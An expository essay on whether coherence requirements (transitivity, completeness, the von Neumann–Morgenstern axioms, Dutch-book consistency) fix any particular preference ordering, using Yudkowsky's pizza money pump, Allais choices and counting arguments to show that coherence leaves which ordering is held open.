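# Does Coherence Require Any Particular Preference Ordering?

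## The pizza case and the question it raises

A coherence argument is an argument that anyone whose preferences do not fit together is open to an avoidable loss. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since the 1920s to defend rules for rational preference and belief, and writers on artificial intelligence have since used them to predict what a very capable machine would be like. These rules, known as coherence requirements, are conditions on how preferences (or degrees of belief) fit together, and none of them requires ranking any particular option above another. Does a rational agent merely have to avoid certain combinations of preferences, or must it rank things in one particular way?

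The pizza example comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI to general readers. Yudkowsky starts from the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. If one person likes onion on a pizza and another likes pineapple, neither has made a mistake. But suppose that one person prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Each preference is unremarkable by itself. Is anything wrong with having all three, apart from making the mathematics less tidy?

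Yudkowsky answers with three trades. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza when the seller offers her an equally fresh slice of pineapple instead for one penny. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she pays. Before the pineapple slice reaches her, the seller offers to replace it with onion for free. She prefers onion to pineapple, so she accepts. The seller then offers to replace the onion with mushroom, again for free, and she accepts because she prefers mushroom to onion. She ends up with the mushroom slice she was originally going to get, but has one penny less.

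A strategy is dominated when some other available strategy is better by the agent's own preferences, whatever happens. Hers is dominated by refusing every offer, which would have left her with the same mushroom slice and the penny. Both strategies end in mushroom, so the comparison depends only on her preferring to keep the penny, not on how she ranks mushroom against onion.

Yudkowsky answers two objections in footnotes. The first is that someone's preference for pineapple over mushroom may be real but too weak to be worth a penny. He suggests that the reader think of a stronger preference instead, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. The second is that the penny has only changed hands, so perhaps nothing bad has happened. He replies that the penny can stand for the time the diner spent swapping slices, which nobody else gained. The loss is the same if the trades begin at a different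 point. In Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a shorter reference page, the diner starts with pineapple, pays a penny for onion, and then swaps for free to mushroom and back to pineapple.

### The basic terms

A preference is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy. A diner strictly prefers onion to pineapple if they rank onion higher, and is indifferent if they rank the two equally.

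A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. For example, a diner might rank onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, or onion first with pineapple and mushroom tied behind it. An agent's separate comparisons must meet two conditions to form an ordering. The first, transitivity, requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so a diner who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom must prefer onion to mushroom. Similarly, an agent who ranks A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, must rank A at least level with C. The second condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who has no view on how mushroom compares with onion, not even that they are equally good, violates completeness.

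Yudkowsky's diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Preferences that run in a circle like this are called a cycle. They violate transitivity, which requires her to prefer onion to mushroom, given her first two preferences.

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that gives higher numbers to preferred ones. No three numbers will do this for the diner. If u stands for the number given to each topping, her preferences require all of the following:

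u(onion) > u(pineapple)
u(pineapple) > u(mushroom)
u(mushroom) > u(onion)

The top two lines together imply u(onion) > u(mushroom), which contradicts the bottom line. The contradiction also shows up in addition. The three lines require u(onion) − u(pineapple), u(pineapple) − u(mushroom) and u(mushroom) − u(onion) all to be greater than zero, but their sum is always zero because each topping's utility is added once and subtracted once.

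Without the cycle, suitable numbers are easy to find. If a diner ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, we can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, since only the order of the numbers matters here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function of this kind exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. A diner with no view about how mushroom compares with onion has no cycle in his preferences, but they are incomplete, so no utility function fits them. Any number for mushroom would be higher than, lower than or equal to the number for onion, and each would imply a view he doesn't have.

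A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with its original holding and less money. It is called a pump because the trades can be repeated. After the third trade, the diner has the mushroom pizza again and the same preferences as before, so the seller can ask for another penny.

### Where the argument comes from

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had the basic idea in a 1926 essay. He remarked that a cunning bettor could make a set of bets with anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, and that person would lose whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the money pump back to Ramsey, but the pizza case involves no gambling, since the diner knows exactly which slice each trade will bring.

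Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced the version with sure outcomes in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the added prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the rank. The department head, who knows these preferences, charges Mr. S. $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too for a further payment.

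Mr. S. is in one way a more instructive example than the diner. He has a sensible reason for each comparison, so it is easy to see how an intelligent person could end up with a cycle. Davidson and colleagues also objected to his preferences on grounds that don't involve money. They proposed that a choice is rational when the chooser prefers no other available option. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another that he could have had. The diner would be in the same position if the seller set out all three pizzas and told her to pick one.

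Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied the argument to AI. Yudkowsky credits him with the remark that somebody who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. In two of Omohundro's own talks, the agent drives itself between different sets of cities. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes an agent that drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, using up time and energy with no benefit to itself. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses Memphis, New York and Chicago. The travel example has an advantage over the pizza trades because the agent wastes fuel even if nobody exploits it.

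### Three conclusions to keep apart

Suppose that the trades work as described. A reader might come away with any of these beliefs:

- The diner must not have this cycle.
- The diner must have some preference ordering over the toppings.
- The diner must have one particular ordering, say onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one above it, and people easily make the mistake of inferring the last from the first. The short answer to the title's question is that the pizza case doesn't support any particular ordering, and showing that the diner needs an ordering at all requires more premises than the case supplies.

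The ban on cyclic preferences has the best support. The trades support it directly, given some premises about how much a penny is worth to the diner and whether she can foresee the later offers.

The claim that she must have some ordering needs more support, because a diner can lack an ordering without having circular preferences. Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple but has no view about how mushroom compares with either. He can't rank all three, but if the seller offers him pineapple in exchange for his mushroom slice and a penny, he has no preference that would lead him to pay, so the trades need not start. Another diner might prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but be indifferent between onion and mushroom. He has a view about every pair, but his preferences are not transitive. He will pay a penny to trade mushroom for pineapple and then swap the pineapple for onion,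 but he can decline the final offer of mushroom and keep the onion slice. To be certain of a profit, the seller has to change the terms, for instance by charging two pennies at the start and handing one back with the mushroom. This relies on the plausible premise that a penny is enough to break a tie, which Yudkowsky's trades did not use.

Defenders of money-pump arguments recognise that these are separate tasks. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) begins with the ban on cycles and then offers further arguments for completeness and for transitivity, all of which he considers compelling. Completeness is more contested than transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think that rationality governs the judgements an agent actually has and does not oblige the agent to have a judgement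 about everything. Yudkowsky ends his essay confident that an agent which is not visibly defeating itself will look like one with consistent utilities and probabilities, but he concedes in a footnote that none of his examples is really a coherence theorem, and that they are closer to intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist.

Yudkowsky is clear that coherence does not require any particular ordering. He writes that he has not derived by pure logic that pineapple must taste better than mushroom to an ideally rational agent, and that a traveller who wants to stop going in circles need not prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, or the reverse. He counts at least six consistent orderings of the toppings, and a diner with any of them keeps her penny. Davidson and colleagues had taken the same position in 1955. They agreed with Kant that one can state purely formal conditions on rational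 valuing but, unlike him, declined to derive any particular evaluation from them. Omohundro, whose conclusions about AI are much more sweeping, still lets designers build in whatever preferences they like. A wealth-seeking system would use its resources to earn money, and an altruistic one might use them to promote world peace.

All of them stop there because the trades, if they succeed, show only that the diner's three preferences cannot all stand together. She has to give something up, but it could be any of the three, just as learning that three statements are not all true doesn't tell you which is false. The loss doesn't settle this either. She ends up with the same mushroom slice and a penny less, and calling that a loss appeals only to her preference for keeping the penny. A substantive value claim is a claim that some particular thing is better, or more worth wanting, than another.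 The argument assumes no such claim about toppings, so it cannot establish one.

### What a judge of the argument has to check

If someone concludes from a coherence argument that a rational agent must prefer pineapple, or must care about all people equally, then the argument also relies on a premise about pineapple or equality, and the judge should find it. That premise may be a good one, but it still needs its own defence, which the threat of losing a penny does not provide.

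The agent must be worse off by its own preferences, and a better plan must have been available to it at the time. Yudkowsky's diner learns of each offer only when it is made. Gustafsson sets a stricter requirement for a proper money-pump argument, which is that the agent knows in advance what decisions it will face and still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

An agent that appears to have cyclic preferences may not have them. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, replies to Omohundro's taxi example with a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person keeps travelling between the three cities, at some expense, and wastes nothing. An observer who saw only the journeys could not tell the commuter from Omohundro's traveller. But the commuter wants to be in different places at different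 times, whereas the traveller is supposed to have all three preferences at once and about the same options.

The seller can exploit the diner whose preferences form a cycle, but not a diner with an ordering or one with no view about mushroom. People often overlook the diner with no view, so the case can seem to show that rationality requires an ordering. Anyone who wants to show this has to find a loss for that diner as well.

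## Counting the orderings that coherence leaves open

Yudkowsky's figure of six orderings is easy to check by listing every pattern of preference a diner could have. Three toppings make three pairs. If we leave out ties for now, the diner can prefer either topping in each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns.

| Onion or pineapple? | Pineapple or mushroom? | Onion or mushroom? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
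| Onion | Pineapple | Onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| Onion | Mushroom | Onion | Onion, mushroom, pineapple |
| Pineapple | Pineapple | Onion | Pineapple, onion, mushroom |
| Pineapple | Pineapple | Mushroom | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Onion | Mushroom | Mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |
| Pineapple | Mushroom | Mushroom | Mushroom, pineapple, onion |
| Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom | Cycle |
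| Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion | Cycle |

Six patterns are orderings. The other two are cycles, namely the one Yudkowsky's diner has and its reverse. There are no other cases. If one topping wins both of its comparisons, it ranks first, and the remaining comparison decides second and third place. If no topping wins both, each must win exactly one of the three comparisons, so the preferences form a cycle.

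Now suppose the seller offers the pizza trades to a diner who ranks pineapple first, mushroom second and onion third, and who will pay a penny for a slice she prefers. She is due to get mushroom. She pays a penny for pineapple and then refuses onion, so the seller never gets to offer her mushroom in place of onion. She has a penny less but a slice she thought was worth the extra penny. A diner who ranks mushroom first refuses the opening offer and keeps both her slice and her penny.

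Even a cleverer seller cannot lead a diner back to the slice she started with if she has an ordering and accepts a swap only when she prefers the new slice. Every swap she accepts moves her up her list, so returning to the first slice would require a swap that moves her down, which she would refuse.

The seller might try to get round this by paying her to take a lower-ranked slice and then charging her more to trade back. The proof covers this case if her list ranks combinations of a slice and a sum of money, assuming only that she prefers more money to less when the slice is the same. Every trade she accepts leaves her at least as high on this list as before. "Mushroom and a penny down" ranks below plain "mushroom", where she began, so no series of trades she accepts can end there. The proof also covers ties, since swapping between equally ranked combinations doesn't move her down the list.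 It works for all six orderings, so it gives her no reason to choose one over another.

A footnote in Yudkowsky's Arbital essay mentions that allowing ties adds more orderings, but it doesn't give the total, which is 13. Six have no ties, three have two toppings tied at the top, three have two tied at the bottom, and one has all three tied. Each pair now has three possible answers instead of two, so there are 27 patterns, of which 14 fail. Two of those are the cycles, and in the other 12 a tie breaks transitivity, as with the earlier diner who was indifferent between onion and mushroom.

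### Swapping the names

Listing the cases shows that coherence doesn't favour any of the three toppings over another. A proof for any number of options can start with the wording of the requirements. Transitivity is a condition on any three options and completeness is a condition on any two, and neither singles out a particular option, such as pineapple.

Swapping the words "pineapple" and "mushroom" throughout any coherent ordering of the toppings produces another coherent ordering. For example, "onion, pineapple, mushroom" becomes "onion, mushroom, pineapple". If the new ordering violated transitivity for some three toppings, swapping the names back would show a violation in the original. Similarly, if the new ordering did not rank some pair, the original would not rank the corresponding pair.

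Let s be the exchange, so that s(pineapple) = mushroom, s(mushroom) = pineapple and s(onion) = onion. Let x be above y in the new list exactly when s(x) is above s(y) in the old one. If x is above y and y is above z in the new list, then s(x) is above s(y) and s(y) is above s(z) in the old list. Since the old list is transitive, s(x) is above s(z) there, so x is above z in the new list.

The exchange sorts the six orderings into pairs:

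- onion, pineapple, mushroom ↔ onion, mushroom, pineapple
- pineapple, onion, mushroom ↔ mushroom, onion, pineapple
- pineapple, mushroom, onion ↔ mushroom, pineapple, onion

Each pair has one ordering with pineapple above mushroom and one with mushroom above pineapple, so three of the six orderings put pineapple higher and three put mushroom higher. When ties are allowed, five of the 13 orderings put pineapple higher, five put mushroom higher, and three rank them equally.

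Now suppose someone claims that coherence requires a preference for pineapple over mushroom. Then every coherent ordering would have to put pineapple higher. But the exchange turns any such ordering into another coherent one that puts mushroom higher, so the claim is false. Nothing in this reasoning depends on pizza or on there being three options, and it works for any two options on a list of any length. (Gambles take more care, because a gamble has other options as its parts and the exchange has to change those too.)

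The symmetry proof does not rule out that coherence requires indifference among all three toppings, because that ordering stays the same when the names are exchanged. The ordering "onion, pineapple, mushroom" does rule it out, since it is complete and transitive and has no ties. A diner can therefore prefer some toppings to others and still be coherent, even though the conditions for coherence are neutral between toppings.

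The proof applies only to conditions that don't refer to any particular option, but the pizza trades also depend on the diner wanting to keep her penny. If we swap "keeps the penny" and "loses the penny", we get a diner who likes getting rid of pennies, so the trades benefit her.

### Ten options

Coherence rules out only two of the eight possible preference patterns in the pizza case, but as the number of options grows, it rules out almost all possible patterns.

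| Options | Pairs | Patterns without ties | Orderings | Share that are orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Ten options make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, and so 2^45 patterns. An ordering has ten candidates for first place, nine for second and so on, so there are 10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orderings. Allowing ties raises the number of orderings to about 102 million and the number of patterns to 3^45, so the share of patterns that are coherent is even smaller.

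One can also measure this in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Describing an arbitrary pattern of preferences over ten options takes 45 bits, one for each pair. Describing one of the 3,628,800 orderings takes about 21.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Coherence therefore settles about 23 of the 45 bits and leaves about 22 open.

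The remaining 22 bits correspond to the yes-or-no questions we would need to ask to learn a stranger's ranking of ten pizzas. If the stranger's preferences could form any pattern, we would have to ask about all 45 pairs, because we could not infer any answer from the others. If we know that the stranger has an ordering, we can skip many of the pairs, but we still need at least 22 questions to be sure of finding it, because 21 answers can distinguish at most 2^21 = 2,097,152 possibilities, which is fewer than the number of orderings. If we know only that the stranger is coherent, we cannot infer which pizza comes first.

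As the list of options gets longer, the share of preference patterns that are coherent shrinks towards zero, while the number of coherent orderings keeps growing. Coherence is therefore a very demanding condition, but it doesn't determine what a rational agent must want. With ten options, it excludes about 35 trillion patterns and gives no basis for choosing among the 3,628,800 different orderings that remain.

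The figure of one in ten million comes from counting patterns. It is not an estimate of how rare coherent people are, because nobody forms preferences by tossing a coin for each pair. Someone who compares pizzas only by price and prefers cheaper ones will have an ordering without trying.

### What follows from preferences an agent already has

Once we know some of the diner's preferences, coherence can determine others. If she prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, only one of the six orderings fits, and it puts onion above mushroom, even if she has never compared those two.

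Suppose we know only that she prefers onion to both pineapple and mushroom. Two orderings fit, one with pineapple second and one with mushroom second, and both are coherent. If we know only that she prefers onion to pineapple, three orderings fit.

If the known preferences are strict and contain no cycle, a preference for A over B follows from them exactly when they contain a chain from A down to B, such as A over C, C over D and D over B. Given such a chain, applying transitivity one link at a time shows that A is preferred to B.

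If there is no such chain, we can add a preference for B over A without creating a cycle, because any new cycle would have to get from A back down to B through the preferences we already had. We can then build a full ordering by finding an option where the diner prefers none of the others to it, putting it first, and ranking the rest below it in the same way. Such an option always exists, because otherwise we could keep moving from each option to a preferred one until we returned to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. This ordering is coherent and puts B above A, so the known preferences did not require A above B.

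How much follows from a set of known preferences depends on which ones they are, and sets of the same size can differ widely. Suppose we know nine of a diner's preferences over ten pizzas. If the diner prefers the first pizza to the second, the second to the third, and so on down to the tenth, the other 36 comparisons follow and only one ordering is possible. If the nine preferences are instead for one favourite pizza over each of the others, no other comparison follows, and 9! = 362,880 orderings remain possible.

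Every conclusion of this sort is conditional, because the diner could avoid it by giving up one of the preferences it rests on. In the pizza example, the ranking of onion above mushroom follows from the two preferences we started with.

### From "some ordering" to "this ordering"

Even if a rational agent must have a complete and transitive ordering, it doesn't follow that every rational agent must have the same one. The two claims are easy to confuse because they can be stated in nearly the same words. "There must be some ordering that the agent has" is true of an agent with any of the six orderings, whereas "there is some ordering that the agent must have" requires one ordering that every rational agent shares.

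W. V. Quine illustrates the difference in *From a Logical Point of View* with a game that cannot end in a tie. Necessarily, one of the players will win, but it doesn't follow that there is a player who necessarily wins. Quine used the game to distinguish "necessarily, something is greater than 7" from "something is necessarily greater than 7", and he thought the second sentence raised serious problems of interpretation. We can use his example without taking a side on that, because it is clear what it would mean for a game to be fixed in one player's favour.

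If there is one ordering that every rational agent must have, then every rational agent must have some ordering. The reverse inference is valid when only one ordering satisfies the argument's premises. For example, a diner who is certain to keep preferring onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom has only one coherent ordering of the three toppings. Without information about her preferences, six orderings are possible, so the inference fails.

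In ordinary prose, writers often slip from claiming that some consistent ordering exists to assuming a particular one by changing "a" to "the". An author argues that a rational agent has a consistent ordering, then later describes what the consistent ordering ranks highest. Asking which ordering the author means usually reveals the mistake.

A more thorough test is to exchange the names of two options throughout the argument. For example, someone might argue, "Anyone who gives to charity rationally must rank charities consistently. So a donor who puts the opera house above malaria nets has made an error of logic." If we exchange the opera house and the malaria nets, the premise is unchanged, but the conclusion is now that a donor who puts malaria nets above the opera house has made an error of logic. The premise can't support both conclusions, and it supports neither more than the other,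 so it supports neither. The donor who prefers the opera house may still be making a mistake, but a critic needs a premise about opera and malaria to show it.

Coherence requirements apply to one agent at a time. If one diner prefers onion to pineapple and another prefers pineapple to onion, these preferences would be contradictory in a single person, but neither diner has a cycle, and neither will pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. If each is holding the slice that the other prefers, they can swap and both be better off.

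### Prices for lives and for fruit

Yudkowsky's Arbital essay has two further examples in which the agent must act on a consistent price. It is easy to move from "there must be some price" to "there is a correct price" without noticing, and these examples are good practice for catching that mistake.

Yudkowsky takes the first from a psychology experiment published in 2000. A hospital administrator named Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or on other hospital needs such as better equipment. According to Yudkowsky, most of the subjects were angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky then gives Robert a budget of $100,000,000 and a list of ways to spend it. A $100,000 dialysis machine saves three lives, the liver transplant saves one, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses saves a hundred. Yudkowsky assumes that Robert cares only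 about the number of lives saved.

Suppose that Robert pays for the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. Paying for the liver makes sense only if he will spend at least $1,000,000 to save a life, but turning down the machine makes sense only if he won't spend $33,334 to save one. No single price per life fits both decisions, and Robert could have done better by his own standard, since buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and left $900,000 over. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, either some price per life fits Robert's choices or he could move the same money around and save more people.

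Yudkowsky notes that the claim that Robert takes every option below his price holds only for options that are small compared with his budget. Robert can't buy a $200,000,000 programme that would save 100,000 people, even though it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4,000,000 left, he may have to spend it on saving 8 people and pass up an option that would save 15 for $5,000,000.

The argument does not determine what the price should be. If Robert accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. He need not have any figure in mind. The price also depends on his circumstances. If his budget doubled, he could afford options further down the list, and his choices would fit a higher price per life even though he valued lives exactly as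 before. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a life is worth $500,000, because that figure depends on Robert's budget and his list of options.

The argument also doesn't show that Robert must value every life equally. Yudkowsky imagines that he values a 10-year-old's life at five times a 70-year-old's, and so moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. This saves six fewer people but is coherent, because he values two children as much as ten old people. Robert cannot coherently give up eight old people for two children in one decision and then give up a child for two old people in another. Together, those decisions would lose six old people and gain only one child, whom he values as much as five old people.

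The second example replaces people with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

Alice could have avoided the problem with many different values for an orange. If she valued an orange at 4.5 apples, she would make the first trade, refuse the others and end with 3 oranges. At 3.5 apples she would refuse all three and keep what she had. At 2.5 she would refuse the first two and accept the last, ending with 11 apples and no oranges. Between any two of these outcomes, one has more apples and the other has more oranges, so we can't tell which is better without knowing how much she likes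 oranges relative to apples. Yudkowsky makes the same point, that coherence doesn't determine whether Alice should care more about oranges or apples, or by what margin. The pizza diner had six orderings to choose from, or 13 with ties, whereas Alice can pick any positive number of apples as the value of an orange.

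## What changes when gambles are added

Alice knows how much fruit each trade will bring her. When the results are uncertain, an agent has to rank gambles, which are options that yield different outcomes with different probabilities. Ranking the outcomes does not determine how to rank the gambles. Suppose a diner ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, and must choose between a pineapple slice and a coin toss that gives onion on heads and mushroom on tails. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her ordering, and so do 100, 7 and 0. The coin toss averages 2 under the first set, the same as pineapple, but 50 under the second, where pineapple is worth 7.

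To get numbers that we can average, we need to know how much better onion is than pineapple, compared with how much better pineapple is than mushroom. Ramsey suggested in 1926 that gambles could measure this, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. We assign 1 to onion and 0 to mushroom, then look for the gamble between them that the diner considers exactly as good as pineapple. If that gamble has a 75% chance of onion, pineapple gets 0.75. Another diner with the same ordering might be indifferent at a 10% chance of onion, and for him pineapple gets 0.1.

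The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

For the first diner, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she takes the pineapple. The second diner takes the coin toss.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This method assumes that people should rank gambles by their average utility, when they might instead go by the worst outcome, for example. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified the average by deriving it from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles as well as to sure outcomes. The other two are new:

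- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say that they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. Independence is more controversial. The idea behind it is that if two gambles give the same outcome when a coin lands tails, only what happens on heads should matter in choosing between them.

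According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. People usually quote only half of this, that an agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function. The converse matters more here, because it means we can assign any numbers we like to the outcomes, rank gambles by expected utility, and get preferences that satisfy the axioms.

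This half is easy to prove. Every gamble gets a number, and numbers are always comparable and never run in a circle, so the ranking is complete and transitive. For continuity, consider a gamble between A and C, and raise the probability of A from 0 to 1. The gamble's expected utility moves smoothly from C's to A's, so at some point it equals B's. For independence, suppose EU(A) is at least EU(B), and mix each with C, so that C has probability 1 − p. The two expected utilities become:

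p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C)
p × EU(B) + (1 − p) × EU(C)

The second term is the same in both lines, so the first line is still at least as large.

The proof works regardless of which outcome gets which number, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one assignment over another. A diner who assigns 1 to onion and 0 to mushroom satisfies the axioms, and would still satisfy them with the numbers swapped. We can also confirm this by exchanging the names "pineapple" and "mushroom", as long as we do so inside every gamble as well as on the list of toppings.

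Adding gambles increases the number of coherent possibilities. Three toppings allowed 13 orderings, counting ties. With gambles there are infinitely many coherent sets of preferences, because in each of the six orderings without ties, the middle topping's utility can be any number between 0 and 1. With ten pizzas and no ties, eight utilities can vary in this way. But once we know the utilities, we can work out the diner's choice between any two gambles over the toppings. For example, if onion is worth 1 to her, pineapple 0.75 and mushroom 0, she will prefer a 40% chance of onion, worth 0.4, to a 50% chance of pineapple, worth 0.375, if she gets mushroom otherwise.

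Setting the bottom and top of the scale at 0 and 1 was only a convention. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for mushroom, pineapple and onion represent the same preferences as 0, 0.75 and 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, because every expected utility changes in the same way and so their order is preserved. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related like this too, with different zero points and different sizes of degree. On every such utility scale, pineapple is three quarters of the way from mushroom to onion.

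But the utility numbers don't measure how much anyone cares about the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with identical preferences over three holidays, including gambles on them. One person might regard the best holiday as a dream come true, while the other regards it as the least bad option. Adding one person's utility to another's therefore requires further premises, such as those in John Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare.

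### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in the early 1950s in which many people violate independence. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay has a slightly adapted version:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Yudkowsky reports that most subjects prefer 1A to 1B, and most prefer 2B to 2A. This pair of answers is appealing because the gamble in the first choice risks a sure million, whereas in the second choice the chooser may well get nothing either way.

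Since the zero point is a convention, let u($0) = 0. An agent who maximises expected utility then prefers the $1 million option under these conditions:

1A over 1B: u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)
2A over 2B: 0.5 × u($1m) > 0.45 × u($5m)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the first, so both choices depend on the same comparison. No utility function fits someone who prefers 1A and 2B, but many fit someone who picks the $1 million option both times or the $5 million option both times.

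| u($1m) | u($5m) | EU of 1A | EU of 1B | EU of 2A | EU of 2B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.5 | 0.4725 | 1A and 2A |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1B and 2B |

Coherence requires only that the two answers agree. A coherent person can choose a certain $1 million over 1B, which pays $4.5 million on average, because the axioms concern average utility and allow the first million to matter far more than the next four. Yudkowsky suggests asking whether the extra $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. The answer might be no for someone who needs $1 million to pay off a debt, but yes for someone who needs $5 million to open a clinic.

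Yudkowsky also describes how someone who gives the common pair of answers can lose money. A switch is set to A. In a minute, a coin toss will decide whether the subject gets nothing or plays the first choice, and the switch will determine whether she gets 1A or 1B. Before the toss, she is choosing between 2A and 2B. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she faces 1B but prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. If it lands heads, she gets nothing and has still lost the first penny. In both cases, she would have done better to leave the switch at A.

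An agent whose utilities for A and B are 1 and 1.05 never touches the switch. An agent whose utilities are 1 and 2 pays a penny to move it to B and leaves it there. Savage, whose axioms are discussed below, first gave the common answers to a version of Allais's problem and later revised one of them.

### The dispute over independence

The subject loses both pennies only if she changes her mind after the coin lands. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and decides at each stage by considering only what can still happen. Critics of independence revived the dispute on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, and some reject the second condition. They favour what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute subject pays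 a penny to move the switch to B and refuses to move it back. Defenders of independence object that once the coin has landed she prefers the certain million, so refusing it means acting against her present preference.

If the critics are right, coherence requires even less than the theorem suggests. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a rational agent may give chances a weight that differs from their probability. Suppose someone has utilities of 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, and gives weights of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.36 to chances of 90%, 50% and 45%. Her first choice is between 1 and 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, so she takes the certain million. Her second is between 0.4 and 0.36 × 1.2 = 0.432, so she takes the chance of $5 million. On this theory, coherence leaves open her attitude to risk as well as her utilities. If the defenders are right, she must favor the $1 million option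 in both choices or the $5 million option in both, but coherence doesn't determine which.

### Degrees of belief

In these examples, a coin or a stated percentage supplies the probabilities. Often an agent has to rely on its own degrees of belief, and there is a coherence argument about those too.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky's example is someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose she considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 on tails. A bettor sells her both for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If her prices were 40 and 50 cents, the bettor would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1.

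Now let her prices be p for heads and 1 − p for tails, where p is between 0 and 1. Suppose she buys x heads tickets and y tails tickets, with negative numbers for tickets she sells. Her net gain in dollars is:

(1 − p) × (x − y) if the coin lands heads
−p × (x − y) if it lands tails

These can't both be negative, so no combination of tickets guarantees a loss. This is true whether p is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01.

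According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the laws of probability. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti had already used "coherent" in 1937 for degrees of belief that are not open to one.

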